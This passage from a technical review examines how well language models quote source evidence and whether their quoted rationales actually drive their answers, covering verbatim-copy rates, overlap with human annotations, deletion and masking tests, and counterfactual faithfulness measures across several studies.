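Older and smaller models often fail to copy text exactly. Jarolím and colleagues tested 16 open models, none newer than 2025, on their 186 Czech and Slovak claims. Mixtral 8x7B did worst, with invalid output for 61.8% of the claims, and Qwen2.5-72B did best. Size did not reliably predict how often a model failed, since the small Llama 3.1 8B failed about as often as the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Jarolím and colleagues suggest constrained decoding, which would prevent a model from writing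 a quotation that isn't in the source.

Elbakian and Carton counted how often a model returned no valid quotation. The rate was below 5% for both models on three datasets of fairly short texts. On the clinical trial reports in Evidence Inference, it was 40.3% for GPT-4 Turbo, the version they used for long documents, and 25.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

These failures also affect the accuracy figures. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on the trial reports was 88.8% when it had to quote evidence first, compared with 80.9% when it did not. The higher figure covers only the 179 of 300 examples with a usable quotation, so part of the gain may come from dropping difficult reports.

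Recent large models copy much more reliably, at least on some tasks. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measures the share of clinical claims in a model's answers that come with a word-for-word quotation from the source. Under the most generous rule for linking quotations to claims, the share was 98.5% for GPT-5.4, 98.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 100% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 63.2% for the older GPT-4.1 mini and 59.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

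On the contracts, however, GPT-5.2's quotations were entirely verbatim for only 48.7% of the statements with marked evidence. The two tasks differ in their prompts, source texts and scoring, so the gap doesn't show that copying improved that much between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Many inexact quotations differ only slightly from the source text. Qwen3.5-9B's quotations were entirely verbatim for 59.7% of the same statements, but the looser matching rules located all except three or four of its quotations.

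### Agreement with people

The next table gives results on 123 contracts. Accuracy covers all 2,091 contract-statement pairs, and the other two columns cover only the 1,188 pairs with marked evidence. Span F1 measures overlap with that evidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Span F1 | All quotations verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.747 | 0.493 | 59.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.771 | 0.594 | 70.9% |
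| Gemma 4 31B | 0.786 | 0.625 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.808 | 0.493 | 48.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on labels | 0.896 | 0.564 | 72.9% |

GPT-5.2 was the most accurate model without extra training, but it tied for the lowest overlap. Gemma would be a better choice for someone who needs a lawyer to check the quotations, although it is slightly less accurate. All of these models are capable, but none is among the strongest of late 2026.

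The overlap scores are low mainly because the models quote too little. Qwen3.5-9B had a precision of 0.83 but a recall of 0.35. People marked about two passages per statement, while the model usually quoted only one. The prompt asks for concise evidence, which may have encouraged this.

The last row shows that training on labels alone can also improve the quotations. The trained model quoted something for 93.4% of the statements with evidence, down from 96.5% before training, so it must have chosen or copied its passages better. These figures, from Nayakanti and colleagues, don't fit well with their suggestion that the trained model quotes evidence for more statements because it gets more labels right. The result comes from a single training run. The dataset has also been public since 2021, so the model may already have seen the contracts and their marked evidence.

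Models can agree with a person better than a second person does. For the Czech and Slovak claims, the two human annotations had an F1 of 48 out of 100 with each other, while Qwen3-14B reached 56 and DeepSeek-R1-32B reached 55 against one of them. Jarolím and colleagues excluded claims for which a model's output was invalid, and they warn that this may inflate that model's score. The annotators were not experts, and every model agreed better with the annotations made in one marking tool than with those made in the other, which suggests that the tool affected how people marked the text.

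Selecting evidence is harder in long documents. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) used Wikipedia articles in which people had highlighted everything relevant to a search query. They matched each model's output to the article by finding the longest sequence of characters that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B returned more than half the article in about 81% of cases, which raised its recall to 0.71 but left its precision at 0.52.

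GPT-4.1 mini did better, but its selections depended on the examples in the prompt. When Saha and colleagues replaced six very short example articles with longer ones, its precision fell from 0.62 to 0.58 and its recall rose from 0.72 to 0.81. Its precision was also lower when the relevant text was scattered (0.50) than when it formed one passage (0.62). This is a concern for court cases, where other text often separates the pieces of evidence. Both models are small and old by late 2026, so stronger ones may handle such documents much better.

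*ResearchQA* (2026) tested eight larger models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on questions about scientific papers. Their answers scored near the maximum for factual quality and completeness, but the quality of their citations varied much more. Claude Opus 4.7 tied for the most complete answers but had the lowest citation precision because it cited too much.

### When the label is wrong

Elbakian and Carton examined whether wrong labels tend to come with wrong evidence. They took 300 examples from each of five datasets and put two worked examples per label in each prompt. The table shows the results for GPT-4 when it quoted evidence before giving a label. The last column gives the share of its wrong labels where it still quoted much of the evidence that people had marked.

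| Dataset | Evidence F1, right labels | Evidence F1, wrong labels | Wrong labels with high recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.71 | 0.59 | 63% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.76 | 0.11 | 76% |
| WikiAttack (Wikipedia comments) | 0.85 | 0.15 | 94% |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 0.62 | 0.38 | 42% |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 0.37 | 0.29 | 20% |

They conclude that accuracy and overlap are strongly correlated on most of the datasets, and that imprecise selection explains more errors than incomplete selection. GPT-4 usually found the marked evidence, but it also quoted misleading text or misread what it had found. The long documents in Evidence Inference and HealthFC were exceptions. In 40 of GPT-4's 55 errors on HealthFC, recall was low and the model answered correctly once the prompt included the marked evidence.

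Several of the published F1 scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro are higher than is possible given its average precision and recall, so precision is a safer measure. On all five datasets, the model's precision was lower when its label was wrong than when its label was right.

Part of this pattern probably comes from the scoring. In WikiAttack, people marked evidence only in comments that contain a personal attack. If a model wrongly labels a harmless comment an attack and quotes a phrase from it, there is no marked evidence to match, so precision is 0 and recall apparently counts as perfect. This would explain why GPT-4's wrong labels on WikiAttack had an average recall of 0.92 but a precision of only 0.18. SciFact has the same problem with claims that an abstract neither supports nor contradicts.

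MultiRC is a fairer test because people marked evidence for every question. Recall was high there for 63% of GPT-4's errors and 54% of Gemini's. This supports the conclusion that the models select evidence imprecisely, but much less strongly than the other two datasets seem to.

### Deleting the quotation and asking again

A researcher can test whether the answer depends on a quotation by deleting the quoted passage and asking the model again in a new conversation. Many commercial models don't provide their probabilities, so the researcher often sees only whether the label changes and would miss a fall in confidence from 0.99 to 0.60.

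Suppose a model assigns Article 3 to the invented case, quotes paragraphs 5 and 6, and gives the same answer after both are deleted. It may have inferred ill-treatment from the remaining paragraphs, such as the complaint to the prosecutor. It may be using prior knowledge of what people arrested by the police usually complain about or, if the case were real and in the training data, of the case itself. Or the quoted paragraphs may have played no part in the answer. A single unchanged answer doesn't show which explanation is right. Deleting more of the evidence can reveal that other paragraphs supported the same answer, and replacing the names and dates can reveal that the model recognised the case.

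Elbakian and Carton faced this ambiguity when they deleted the evidence that people had marked. On 50 clinical trial questions for which GPT-4 had missed much of that evidence, the model still gave the right label 38 times after the deletion. They take this as a sign that the reports contained other usable evidence, so the misses did little harm. That is plausible for long reports that repeat their findings, but GPT-4 may also have gotten some labels right from prior knowledge or by chance.

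In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) compared deletion scores with overlap while changing the language of the explanation and keeping the input the same. They translated examples from e-SNLI, FEVER and HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave a label, copied evidence from the input without translating it, and wrote an explanation in either the input's language or English.

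Comprehensiveness here is the share of labels that change when the quoted words are masked. Sufficiency, in the reversed version used here, is the share that stay the same when everything else is masked. Higher is better for both. The table shows Qwen's results for Hindi, with the score for Hindi explanations first and English explanations second.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Overlap (token F1) |
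|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.72 → 0.46 | 0.25 → 0.39 | 0.42 → 0.47 |
| FEVER | 0.58 → 0.10 | 0.33 → 0.61 | 0.20 → 0.24 |
| HateXplain | 0.62 → 0.57 | 0.31 → 0.36 | 0.35 → 0.29 |

With English explanations, comprehensiveness fell and sufficiency rose in all 24 combinations of dataset, language and model, so the answers depended less on the quoted evidence. Accuracy barely changed. Overlap with human rationales rose in 16 combinations, so someone who looked only at overlap would often have preferred the English version.

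In one example text, it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella. Qwen had to judge whether she used the umbrella because of the rain. When it explained its answer in Hindi, it quoted both the rain and the umbrella, and masking those words changed the answer. When it explained its answer in English, it quoted only the rain, and masking that did not change the answer.

The English version quotes less in the example, but shorter quotations alone can't explain its worse scores, because they should also lower sufficiency, which rose everywhere. Banerjee and colleagues think asking for English pushes the model towards passages that read like a neat summary. The effect was much smaller for Llama on some tasks. Both models are small, so larger ones may behave differently.

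### Changing the text instead

Deleting a passage leaves a gap, which may itself affect the answer. A researcher can instead edit the passage and check whether the answer changes accordingly. If the researcher removes the accusation against the officers from paragraph 5 and changes paragraph 6 so that the doctor finds no injuries, a model that relies on those paragraphs should usually no longer include Article 3 in its answer.

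The Counterfactual Test, which Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a word to the model's input. If the new word changes the model's answer, the explanation should mention it. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with Qwen2.5-72B. Given a text about an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, the model assigned a 99.8% probability to the answer that the text left open whether he was outdoors. Changing "building" to "greyish building" led it to assign a 93.8% probability to his being outdoors. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not "greyish".

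The test score is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention:

score = answer-changing words mentioned / all answer-changing words

Siegel and colleagues prove that a model can get a perfect score with uninformative explanations. Their example is a model that picks labels at random and repeats the entire input as its explanation. The explanation contains any word the tester adds, so the model scores 1 on any dataset, even though the explanation is the same whether or not a word affected the answer. The equivalent for court cases would be to quote all twelve paragraphs.

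To prevent this, they also count how often explanations mention added words that did not change the answer. Suppose a tester adds 100 words, one at a time, and ten of them change the answer:

| Explanations | Answer-changing words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Counterfactual Test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Brief | 5 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
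| Whole input repeated | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 1.00 | None |

The correlation measures whether words that change the answer also tend to appear in the explanation. Repeating the whole input earns no credit, but the measure favours brief explanations when few words change the answer. On one dataset, only 1.4% of the added words changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, F-AUROC, which uses explanations of different lengths from the same model. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of answer-changing words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned. If the detailed and brief explanations above come from one model, the area is 0.84. Repeating the input gives 0.50, the lowest possible value.

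They tested 75 models, none newer than early 2025, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones from the same family. This is encouraging, but the tasks were short common-sense questions, where the reasons that sound natural to people may also work best for the model. The explanations were free text rather than quotations. The test also misses redundant reasons, because a second good reason for an answer doesn't change that answer.

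A language model may also reach its answer through reasoning it never writes down. Measuring overlap with human evidence cannot reveal this reasoning, because it only compares the passages the model quoted with those that people marked. One model might predict Article 3 by weighing the custody record against the injuries, while another might recognise the case and recall the judgment. Both would have an F1 of 1.00 if they quoted paragraphs 3, 5, 6 and 9.
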